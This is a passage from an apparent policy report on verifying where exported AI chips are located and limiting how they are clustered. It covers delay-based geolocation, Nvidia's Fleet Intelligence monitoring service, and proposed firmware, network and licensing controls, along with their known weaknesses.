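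The number of landmark servers needed depends on how precise the location must be. IAPS expects several dozen to be enough to confirm that chips are outside restricted countries. A few could cover each of Africa, Australia, Western Europe and the Americas, where most sites are far from China or Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each major city or small region. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near major data centres. Operators could rent the servers from cloud companies, but they would have to choose sites carefully, because a server with a direct link to the chip owner's internet provider gives better results than one whose traffic first crosses a cloud company's private network.

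Attackers could also target the landmarks. Someone who took over the Singapore landmark could make it report a 4 ms reply from a chip in Shenzhen. If one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, an attacker needs to compromise only one landmark to defeat the system. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent location by about 700 km. Requiring fast replies to two or more independent landmarks would help, but places like Hanoi would then need several servers of their own.

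Landmarks inside China would be especially vulnerable because Chinese authorities could physically access them. They would locate chips in China more precisely, but enforcement doesn't require that precision because the verifier only needs to confirm that chips are in permitted places, which it can do with landmarks outside China. An attacker could also flood landmarks with traffic to stop them from answering. The unsigned outline describes this as manageable because most such attacks last only hours and the system could repeat its measurements later.

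### Measured accuracy

The most detailed measurements on AI hardware come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. The researchers rented several GPUs and tested whether network timing agreed with the locations the providers claimed. For a B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices hosted by volunteers around the world. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, the researchers discarded one because its measured time was physically impossible for its registered location. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

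The B200 result depended heavily on one nearby device, which received its reply in 0.79 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, that delay means the chip was at most 79 km away. For an older V100 GPU, the tightest limit from a single device was 298 km. The measurements placed that machine within 270 km of its claimed site and again ruled out all 11 false locations.

A test that obtained times for only 30 of 48 landmarks did much worse. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The researchers could not tell from the timings whether the machine was in Sofia, as claimed, or in Reykjavik, and had to use information about its network to decide.

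These tests show how precise internet timing can be, but they did not locate the GPUs securely. The devices timed replies from an open network port on the host machine, while the researchers identified the GPU separately from timing patterns in its memory. A dishonest provider could have answered the port from one place and run the GPU in another. The measured times also exclude the time a GPU would need to sign a reply. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 0.79 ms reply would be just fast enough to show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China, but signing could add no more than about 0.14 ms before the circle of possible locations reached China.

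Earlier studies of ordinary computers on the internet found similar precision. According to the unsigned outline, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz (2022) used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe with a median error of under 100 km. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar results in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km under excellent conditions, but gives a general error range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods.

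Engineers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a small team of data-centre security experts built a prototype in a few weeks from readily available software. Transformer adds that the team used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. These accounts do not name the team or give an error figure, the number of trials, or any result against an owner trying to cheat. The demonstration is good evidence that existing H100s can take part in a timed check, but it does not show how accurate the check is.

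Supporters of mandatory checks often quote a single accuracy figure. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is precise enough to identify the country almost perfectly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50 miles without citing a study. With a median error of 60 miles, half of the errors are larger. If the only question is whether a chip is in China, errors of that size would rarely matter for a chip in Singapore but could easily matter for one in Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border.

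Nvidia's monitoring software now estimates a chip's location by timing messages to servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official said the estimates would be about as precise as those of other internet-based services (Reuters, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, 2025, via the Deccan Chronicle).

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

A GPS receiver uses satellite signals to calculate its position to within about 3 metres in good conditions, which is far more precise than timing over the internet. But data-centre walls often block the signals, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so an attacker can broadcast false ones. IAPS cites researchers who built a device that could do this for about $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments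 detecting the change. A GPS check also relies on the chip's owner to provide a genuine signal.

Military GPS uses more secure, encrypted signals, but chip owners have no access to them. Galileo, the European satellite system, also offers a more secure service, which lets receivers check whether its messages are authentic. O'Gara and colleagues think this could help at sites near restricted countries, though the owner would need to install an antenna. The system might also need a secure clock near the chip to detect signals that someone had recorded and replayed.

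Even an authentic signal locates only the antenna, so an owner could put the antenna in Hanoi and send its readings to a GPU in Nanning unless another check tied the GPU to the antenna. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest sending the landmark's timed messages through satellites, or putting the landmarks on satellites. The chip's timed reply would still be the evidence of its location, but the messages would avoid the detours of the ordinary internet.

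Internet-address lookup is cheaper and needs no change to the chip. Every device on the internet communicates through a numerical address, and databases record roughly where network operators use each block of addresses. But an owner can send traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that replaces the original address with its own, so a machine in Shenzhen can appear to be in Singapore. Locating a device from nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile-phone masts is more precise, often to within 50 to 500 metres, but it usually requires an antenna and is also easy to fool. IAPS cites an attack costing less than $120 against methods of this type.

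IAPS considers satellite positioning and address lookup adequate only for owners who have little to gain from cheating and would be very worried about getting caught. Both methods can still support a timing check. If a chip's owner says it is in Hanoi but its messages pass through a Chinese internet provider, investigators have a reason to look more closely. In the Sofia test, this kind of network information ruled out Reykjavik when the timings could not. An address in the right country is less useful, because it doesn't make up for a slow reply.

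### Offline chips and remote users

Like attestation, a timed check works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in storage, when smugglers may divert them. If BIS had a registry of exported chips, it could at least see which ones had failed to reply by the expected date. Even in a working data centre, firewalls usually block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner would have to let the landmarks' messages through.

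Some secure data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to combine air-gapping with remote location checks. The practical alternative is to verify the chips on site. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists timed checks through a landmark as one acceptable method, alongside on-site audits and certification by American companies that keep secure control of their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that audits and certification would let air-gapped sites comply.

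Measuring signal delay also can't detect whether someone is using a chip remotely. If a company in Shenzhen rented a GPU in Johor, Malaysia, the chip would pass the check because it is in Johor. The unsigned outline treats such rentals as outside the scope of location verification and leaves them to other enforcement methods.

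## Monitoring by the chip vendor after sale

A single location check shows only where a chip was that day, so noticing that a chip has gone missing requires repeated checks and a record of sales to compare them with. Nvidia does part of this through Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. It first promoted the service as a way for operators to find overheating, idle or faulty hardware, and later made it part of its export compliance. The operator still installs the software, labels its own sites and can switch the monitoring off.

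### What the software collects

Each monitored server runs a small program called an agent. The operator gets a token from Nvidia's website and uses it to enrol the server, which appears in an online inventory within about five minutes. From then on, the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud, and the operator views the data on a dashboard.

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. The agent sends details of the machine once, and again if they change. These include its operating system, network addresses and last start time, and the model, serial number and firmware version of each GPU. The agent also takes regular readings of temperature, power, memory use, errors and how busy each GPU is. The readings distinguish the low-precision arithmetic typical of AI from the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulations. They also include how much data each GPU exchanges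 with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

No item on the list shows what a job contains or who rented the machine, but an analyst could still draw some conclusions from the readings. For example, if thousands of GPUs at one site ran near full power for two months and exchanged data constantly, they were probably training a large model.

Nvidia hosts the data for all operators' machines, and each operator can see the data for its own. Nvidia also plans to use anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures. Companies that rent servers can use the service too, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that a cloud provider can set its own alerts for machines it has rented out. Nvidia may therefore have a record of some tenants, but an account name wouldn't necessarily reveal a parent company in China. BIS appears to have no direct access;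 Nvidia describes the service as a tool customers use to verify their chips for BIS audits.

The agent can't change or disable a GPU. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it described the data as read-only and said its GPUs contain no kill switch, a function that would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so outsiders can check what the agent does, but the code doesn't show what is built into the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off any smuggled GPUs it found in China through the service. It could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

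### How the service identifies and locates a GPU

The service's most useful product for an export inspector is its inventory report. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the report lists each server's GPU serial numbers, city, country, coordinates and latest integrity result. It also gives the date the operator enrolled the server and the date of any removal, so an operator can't hide a missing server simply by deleting it from the inventory.

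Nvidia can digitally sign the report so that BIS can detect any later changes. But the operator can limit the report to certain sites, groups of servers or dates before Nvidia signs it. The signature would still be valid if the report left out the one site with missing servers, so BIS would need to ask for the full inventory and compare it with sales records.

The service can use attestation to authenticate a GPU's listed identity only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It also accepts Hopper GPUs and now those from the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, so it can count many chips that it can't authenticate.

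Nvidia explains less about how it determines location. The agent's list of machine details includes a public internet address but no coordinates, so the service apparently works out the position. Nvidia says it times messages to its own servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines communication delay with other data from the server. Neither account establishes whether the GPU signs the timed messages. If it doesn't, a server in Singapore could answer for GPUs elsewhere.

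| Information | Where it comes from | How an owner could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Site label | The operator enters it | Enter a false label |
| Serial number | The agent reads it on the server | Alter the agent, though attestation can expose a false identity on newer GPUs |
| Internet address | The agent reports it | Send traffic through a proxy or alter the agent |
| City and coordinates | Nvidia's service estimates them | Use a proxy or, if the GPU doesn't sign the timed messages, let another machine reply |
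| Integrity result | Nvidia checks evidence signed by the GPU | Withhold the evidence |
| Time last seen | The agent checks in | Stop the agent or run an altered copy |

A proxy alone is not suspicious, because many data centres use one for security. Nvidia's *Usage* guide tells operators behind a firewall to check their proxy settings if the agent can't send data. A more precise location estimate would help, but nearby sites would still be hard to tell apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of timed checks at about 20 miles at best. Central Singapore is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so the service might miss a move across the border.

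### From an optional tool to a requirement

Participation was voluntary when Nvidia announced the service in December 2025. Operators that wanted to find failing hardware had a reason to sign up, but smugglers did not. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN. Later versions added features that would help an auditor, including signed reports and a more reliable signal that the agent is running.

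The pressure to join increased in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers that did not need this status could apparently still stay out.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds outside the United States. The announcement came 11 days after BIS's new licensing rule took effect and three days before Huang's Senate testimony. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips were still there.

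Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but gave no total for the GPUs it has sold, so the share covered is unknown. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not specify when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. If the service is a condition of buying, as Voltgrid News describes it, Nvidia has considerable influence over a neocloud that wants more chips, but much less over one that already has enough.

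Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would gladly promise to install the service if that helped it win approval for its customers. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance under the BIS rule.

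### Who is outside the requirement

The announced requirement depends on a company's business and nationality, not on the risk that a particular chip will be diverted. It does not cover a foreign bank or university that buys GPUs for its own use, because neither is a neocloud. It also does not cover an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, even if its servers stand next to those of a Malaysian company that has to enrol.

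Resellers and distributors are a larger gap, because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them, and the agent can't report on a server that is still in its box. The shell companies in Grunewald's account of smuggling could receive a shipment, relabel it and send it on without running the software. Small purchases by Chinese universities through intermediaries, like those C4ADS traced, also fall outside the requirement. The requirement would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025, since their holders won't enrol them voluntarily.

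Nvidia could still use the requirement to limit how many chips it loses to a front company posing as a neocloud. For example, it could approve 100 servers and hold back the next 900 until the first 100 appeared in the inventory at the declared site. A front company could divert the first delivery but would have trouble getting the second. Nvidia often sells through server makers, so those companies would have to hold back deliveries too.

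### What silence can mean

Fleet Intelligence can show that a declared server was running, apparently in the right place, when it last checked in. It is unlikely to show a smuggled server running in Shenzhen, because the smuggler can stop the agent with one command. Nvidia would usually see an enrolled server stop reporting or a newly sold one never start reporting.

Either can happen for innocent reasons. Servers break down, and new ones may wait in storage for months while a data centre gets power and cooling. An operator may retire a machine or run it on an isolated network. For such networks, the agent has an offline mode that saves its readings to files. An inspector could compare these files with other records, but would need to visit the site to confirm that the files were genuine.

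The monitoring software can also fail. Nvidia's release notes describe a fault that stopped agents from sending data when a GPU driver froze. Another fault stopped a server from reporting its initial details if the software failed to detect just one of its GPUs. An earlier version reported duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 GPUs. An export auditor could have mistaken the duplicates for an attempt to use one chip's identity for another.

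The number of silent servers and the length of the silence help separate these cases. Suppose a neocloud has 125 servers with eight GPUs each, and 2% of the servers are offline on an ordinary day. Nvidia would then expect two or three servers to be silent. The theft of two servers might go unnoticed at first, but the operator should eventually be able to return any broken server to service or show a repair or disposal record for it. If 40 servers fell silent on the same day, separate breakdowns would be very unlikely to be the cause. A network fault could be, but most of the servers should reappear once the operator fixed it.

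| What Nvidia sees | Possible innocent reason | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| A few servers stop reporting | Repair or retirement | Months pass and the operator has no record of what happened to them |
| Many servers stop together | Network or power failure | The rest of the site is working, but the operator can't restart the missing servers |
| New servers never report | Storage or construction delays | The buyer has no suitable building but orders more |
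| A site never connects | Isolated network | The operator refuses an inspection |
| A GPU reappears under another owner | Legal resale | The new owner can't show a required licence |

If a few servers are missing, Nvidia could ask for repair records. If a large group is missing, an inspector could choose serial numbers at random and give the operator a few days to switch those machines on. An honest operator may need time to unpack the machines but can eventually make them respond, while one that has sold them can only make excuses or try to get them back.

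All of this depends on knowing which serial numbers the neocloud received. When chips pass through a server maker and a reseller, Nvidia needs to get that information from them.

If Nvidia had required Megaspeed to enrol every chip within a fixed time of delivery, it could have compared enrolments with sales while shipments were still arriving, and might have noticed the shortfall before its auditors found it late in 2025. But the comparison would not have shown whether an unenrolled chip was in a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese data centre, so someone would still have had to inspect the stock in person.

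A smuggler may also fake activity so that the reports don't stop. On Hopper servers, an altered agent could keep reporting GPUs that had left the building. With the newer Blackwell GPUs, an operator could run a diverted server in China and send its reports through Singapore. The attestation would be valid, so only a sound location check could expose the move. Regulators therefore can't treat a complete inventory as proof that nothing is missing, especially if it contains many Hopper GPUs.

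### Nvidia as both seller and monitor

Nvidia earns money from a chip whether or not it ends up in China, and may lose a customer if it reports a suspected diversion. It also controls much of the evidence, because it runs attestation, estimates each GPU's location and signs the inventory report. Voltgrid News notes that the announcement does not specify whether BIS will receive data outside audits. If 1,000 GPUs stopped sending data, Nvidia could know long before BIS unless it commits to reporting suspicious gaps.

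Nvidia's record gives outsiders some reason to want independent checks. The company publicly disputed for years that anyone was diverting its chips, and it did not publish how many chips it found in Megaspeed's other warehouses. This doesn't prove that Nvidia concealed diversion, but BIS would be relying on a company that has a commercial interest in finding little diversion and would contradict its own past statements if it found a lot.

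Involving Nvidia also has advantages. It has the keys and technical knowledge to authenticate its chips, and it can refuse further sales. It depends on BIS for export licences and could face legal consequences if it knowingly supplied a smuggler. Monitoring would make it harder for Nvidia to claim it didn't know about smuggling, because its own records would show when a customer's servers disappeared. However, those records could also embarrass the company, which gives it a motive to set generous deadlines or accept weak explanations.

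In November 2026, Nvidia's board created a committee to supervise national security policy and export compliance. The company is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team that assesses the national security risks of products and customers, but will report only to Huang. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, while an independent investigation continued into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. In these circumstances, having the compliance officer also report to the board is an important protection. Outsiders cannot yet judge how these arrangements work in practice.

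BIS could depend less on Nvidia by setting up the registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose and by choosing which sites to inspect. It could also ask operators for direct access to their monitoring data. Customers can now retrieve all of their Fleet Intelligence data through a public software interface, according to Nvidia's release notes, so an operator could share more than a prepared report. BIS would still rely on Nvidia for location estimates and attestation.

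Other chip vendors don't provide an easy independent check on Nvidia's monitoring. Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia to check Nvidia GPUs. AMD, which sells competing AI chips, offers monitoring tools such as its Device Metrics Exporter. This program sends readings to a system the operator runs, so it doesn't by itself give AMD a central record of where its chips are. Nvidia's requirement doesn't bind its competitors, so a neocloud that objects to monitoring could buy from one of them instead.

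## How software could stop chips from being linked into clusters

Nvidia's monitoring data may show that thousands of GPUs are working together, but stopping them would require anti-clustering software. This software would slow or block the links between GPUs if the group exceeded what its licence allows. As of December 2026, no chip vendor has documented a product that does this for export control. The published designs are proposals, many of them prompted by a question BIS asked the public in 2023.

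### How chips are linked

Data centres link AI chips in layers. The fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join the chips inside one server or rack. A slower network of cards, cables and switches joins the servers or racks to each other. In the eight-GPU server that Dell Technologies describes, each GPU connects to a matching network card over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's components. Two more cards handle storage and management traffic.

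The table gives the speed available to each GPU, in each direction, on two Nvidia systems.

| Layer | H200 server | GB300 rack (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 450 GB/s, among 8 GPUs | 900 GB/s, among 72 GPUs |
| Network between servers or racks | 50 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

Nvidia usually adds the two directions together, so its specifications list NVLink at 900 GB/s for the H200 and 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell. Its newer Vera Rubin racks double Blackwell's speed on both layers. Other vendors offer similar links. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* describes a rack that uses standard Ethernet switch chips to join 72 GPUs at up to 260 TB/s in total, or about 3.6 TB/s per GPU.

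Software makes linked chips work as a cluster. When a training job starts on Nvidia hardware, a communication library called NCCL numbers the GPUs, finds the fastest routes between them and manages the transfers. For a model with a trillion parameters, the GPUs combine 2 TB of corrections after each batch of data, at two bytes per correction. NCCL often arranges GPUs in a ring, where each one passes partial sums to the next, so a GPU can work on a job with 10,000 others while exchanging data directly with only two of them.

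### From slower links to smaller groups

The US first tried to restrict linking in October 2022, with a rule that controlled a powerful chip only if its links to other chips could also carry at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut to 400 GB/s, and sold them legally in China.

The cap did little to prevent large clusters because it did not restrict the network between servers. An H800's NVLink, at 400 GB/s (200 GB/s each way), was still four times as fast as a 50 GB/s connection on that network. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth to decide which chips to control and relied on measures of processing power instead.

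In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for ideas for a different technical limit, one that would stop controlled chips from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large AI models with dangerous capabilities. BIS could exempt chips with such a limit from the controls. It wanted specific proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with the time and cost of bringing them to market and an estimate of demand.

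BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI chips that exchange data freely with each other but can't exchange more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the product. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in tamper-proof silicon.

Together, 256 H100s have about 20 TB of memory, enough to hold the 16 TB that training a trillion-parameter model requires. But at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would need about 31 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. In three months they could complete about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly two and a half times the computation used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. This fits BIS's stated aim of still allowing small- or medium-scale training.

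To go faster, an owner would have to combine several sets, and the outside limit would make this very slow. Without the limit, 256 H200s, each with a 50 GB/s network connection, could send 2 TB of corrections to another set in under a fifth of a second. With a 1 GB/s limit, the same transfer would take 33 minutes. If a run needed 100,000 rounds of corrections, the transfers alone would take more than six years, unless the developer used a training method that exchanges data far less often.

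The limit would affect running a finished model much less. If each of the 256 chips produced 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes per token, the output would total about 10 MB/s, or 1% of the limit. BIS would also have accepted a limit in only one direction, so a designer could let owners load models and data quickly while restricting what the set sends out. Chips can't combine their corrections if none of them can send quickly.

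### Replies to BIS

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues gave the most detailed answer in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Its subtitle repeats BIS's phrase about exempting controlled chips. The report proposed two mechanisms, the fixed set and offline licensing. A fixed set is a group of chips, chosen in advance, that can exchange data at full speed only with each other. Offline licensing makes a chip stop working unless it has a valid licence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) quotes the RAND report's aim of preventing "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer", which suggests that Kulp and colleagues also had gaming GPUs in mind.

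In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, suggested that a chip could require remote approval when it detects that it is in a cluster of a certain size or speed. They argued that much of this could run on existing hardware. The demonstration they described ran a single AI model on Intel processors and let the model's owner measure its use and shut it off, but it did not count or limit linked chips. They acknowledged that it was too slow to deploy and needed protection against some hardware attacks.

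Not every reply addressed the question. CSET, for example, answered BIS's separate question about customers who rent computing power over the cloud.

After the consultation, policy papers continued to propose looser controls in exchange for technical limits. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended exempting chips with defined security features from new restrictions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets, bandwidth limits and offline licensing as features the government could require before export.

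### How a fixed set would work

BIS's example and the review by O'Gara and colleagues describe the main parts of a fixed set but not a complete protocol. The parts could fit together as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses the chips in the set, and stores a signed list of all their public keys in each one.
2. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number. The other chip signs it with its device key and returns it.
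3. Each chip checks the signature against its list.
4. If both are on the list, they agree on a temporary encryption key and exchange data at full speed.
5. If either is not, the chips keep the link below the slow limit or close it.

Encryption is important because the owner controls everything between the chips. A set of 256 H200s would fill 32 servers, so much of the traffic between the chips would have to cross the owner's network cards, cables and switches. If the chips only checked each other's identity at the start, the owner could let two listed chips complete the check and then replace one of them with an unlisted chip. With encryption, the unlisted chip could not read the data or send any that the other chip would accept.

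O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt data on PCIe but would probably need more of them to encrypt NVLink. Blackwell already encrypts NVLink, so part of the hardware exists, but restricting chips to a fixed set would also require rules about which chips may obtain a key. Without suitable circuits, chips could challenge each other at random moments to prove their identity, though O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure.

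Software could block a chip's direct NVLink connections to chips outside its set, but it can't block all outside traffic, because the chip has to load models, receive users' requests and return answers. It also can't easily distinguish harmless traffic from training traffic, because data arriving over PCIe could come from a disk or from another GPU through the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues identify this indirect route as a way around a limit on NVLink, although it would be slower. They suggest adding delay to PCIe to make the route less useful.

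Slowing PCIe would also affect honest users. Operators often move data between a GPU and the server's main memory when a model doesn't fit on the GPU, and they regularly save copies of a model during training. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that limits on communication outside an approved group could interfere with workloads that regulators have no reason to restrict.

An attacker wouldn't have to defeat the limit on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe splitting a training run across several sets of chips and using a few compromised chips to carry the combined corrections between them. One compromised H200 with an unrestricted 50 GB/s connection could send 2 TB in 40 seconds, and eight could do it in five seconds. The other 248 chips in the set could operate within every rule, since they would exchange data only with chips on their list.

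### Replacing a failed chip

Chips in large clusters fail regularly. If 5% failed each year, a set of 256 would lose about 13. Kulp's design fixes in advance which chips belong to a set, so a new chip can't simply replace a broken one. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace chips securely as an open problem.

The simplest way to handle failed chips is to let the set shrink, but the buyer would then lose computing power each year. The manufacturer could instead include spare chips from the start. The firmware would have to keep each spare inactive until another chip failed, because spares that could run alongside the others would only make the set larger.

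The manufacturer could also sign a new list that replaces the broken chip's key with the new chip's. Every remaining chip would need the new list and would have to reject older lists, just as devices can reject outdated firmware. The manufacturer would also need the broken chip back, or proof that it was destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could report 100 working chips as broken, receive 100 replacements and keep using the old ones as a separate group.

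Any way of updating the list also gives attackers another target. If someone stole the manufacturer's signing key, they could add any number of chips to a set.

### Caps that a regulator can change

A fixed set works poorly for a customer whose needs change. A cloud company approved for 256 chips in January and 1,000 in June would have to replace hardware or get new lists for every chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip would still check the identities of the chips it connects to, but it would have a maximum number of partners instead of a permanent list. A regulator or another trusted body could raise or lower that maximum, and lowering it would make the chip restrict or shut down its links.

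However, a cap on each chip's direct partners wouldn't limit the size of a cluster. In a ring of 10,000 GPUs, each GPU exchanges data directly with only two others, so all of them would comply with a cap of 256. The cap would have to count every chip in the job, including those that a given chip never contacts directly. For example, the regulator could assign each chip to a numbered group of limited size, and chips would reject connections from other groups. This would work much like a fixed set whose membership the regulator can change.

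An adjustable cap also makes the system easier to attack. O'Gara and colleagues mention that someone could send chips a false instruction to raise the cap. They leave open whether an adjustable cap can withstand even an attacker with moderate resources.

### Limits in the driver and communication library

The easiest place to put a limit is in the server's software. NCCL already requires the number of GPUs joining a job, so a modified version could check that number against the licence and stop the job from starting if it was too high. The driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU, could similarly block links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues also mention two Nvidia management tools, UFM for networks and DCGM for GPUs, that already give operators detailed information about a cluster.

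The owner has full control of this software. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code, so the owner could delete the check and rebuild the library. The owner could also use a different library. In 2024, a small company called tiny corp removed a similar restriction on Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, which shipped without support for exchanging data directly with each other. The company published a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver that enabled these exchanges.

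O'Gara and colleagues consider management software the easiest option for a cooperative owner, but doubt that regulators could rely on it against someone willing to tamper with it. They also note that data centres mix equipment and management tools from several suppliers, so one program may not work everywhere. Software limits could still prevent accidental violations, such as an engineer adding new servers to a job without realising that the licence doesn't cover the larger cluster.

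### Limits in chip firmware

Firmware on the GPU could check the identity of every chip that tries to connect, or measure how much data passes over each link. If a chip was not authorised or traffic exceeded the licensed amount, the firmware could turn off NVLink or reduce its speed. The owner couldn't simply remove the check, because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by the vendor.

The H100 already has some of the necessary counters. Ansari reports that they track NVLink and PCIe traffic as well as computation, and that a vendor could add logic to enforce limits set by a licence. This would be cheaper than designing new circuits. But engineers built the counters to find faults, and other programs can reach them through firmware interfaces, so Ansari considers this option weaker against a hostile owner than designs with dedicated security hardware.

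A traffic meter also can't measure the size of a cluster. A GPU in a ring of 10,000 may send about as much data for each batch as one in a ring of 100, because it sends more pieces but each piece is smaller. The meter could show that a chip is exchanging a lot of data, but the firmware would need authenticated identities to count the chips involved.

As with other firmware protections, a single flaw could affect every chip of the same model, so a limit that had held for years could fail on all of them at once. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) expects such flaws to be harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, because the chips are in an adversary's hands.

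### Limits in network cards and switches

Network equipment could enforce a limit by slowing or blocking traffic between groups of servers. A network card handles the traffic of one server, and a switch connects many servers. Either could check the addresses or keys of the devices connected to it and drop traffic to any that the licence doesn't cover.

A card or switch cannot observe the whole cluster because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, it receives information only about the devices directly connected to it. The fastest current switch chip, Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, handles 102.4 terabits per second, according to Gazettabyte's *Tomahawk 6*. That is enough for 128 connections at the 800 gigabits per second that each GPU in a GB300 rack uses. Two layers of such switches could join 8,192 GPUs at full speed, though no single switch would have more than 128 devices attached. A limit on cluster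 size would therefore require either switches that share information or a central controller that the regulator trusts.

The owner of network equipment can usually change its settings, and can also replace it. If Nvidia built a limit into its own switches, a buyer could use Broadcom-based ones instead. Covering every supplier would mean restricting equipment that companies also use for work unrelated to AI, and O'Gara and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

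Regulators could rely on the physical layout instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes arranging chips in small pods, with fast links within each pod and very slow links between pods, to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times longer than on a fully connected cluster. With pods as small as four chips, the operator could also show that its hardware is badly suited to running very large models.

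An inspector can check this layout by examining the cables, without trusting any firmware. But the operator could add cables after the inspector leaves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests cameras and tamper-resistant enclosures to prevent this. These may be practical for a few large sites under an international agreement, but BIS would have difficulty maintaining them at every foreign data centre that buys American chips.

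### Licences that expire

An owner can keep a generous cap by taking the chips offline and ignoring an order to lower it. Expiring licences address this. The regulator or vendor would send each chip a signed licence allowing it to join a group of, for example, up to 256 chips. When the licence expired, the chip would stop working or work only in a smaller group until it received a new one.

O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that expire after a certain amount of computation. These are harder to cheat than licences that expire on a set date, which an owner could get around by setting back the chip's clock. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use up a licence for 3 × 10^21 operations in about 87 days. The chip would also have to keep a record of used licences, or the owner could load the same one again.

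Existing chips could run a minimal form of offline licensing within about a year if they can verify their firmware, block older versions of it and store data securely when switched off. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. An owner could still defeat this minimal form of licensing by physically attacking the hardware.

Licences could be delivered as files, so the chip would not need an internet connection. That would suit air-gapped data centres, which remote location checks can't easily cover. But the issuer would have to produce about 420,000 of these 87-day licences a year for a company with 100,000 H100s, and if its system failed for long enough, legitimate chips would stop. Whoever held the signing key could also shut down a customer's chips by refusing to renew their licences, which makes an expiring licence similar to a kill switch.

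### Signed reports of cluster size

A less intrusive option is to have chips report the size of their cluster without limiting that size. Each chip would sign a list of the chips it had exchanged data with, and a verifier would combine the lists into a map. If the owner withheld one chip's report, that chip would still appear on its partners' lists. To conceal it, the owner would also have to hide every chip connected to it, and the verifier could compare the remaining total with the number of chips sold.

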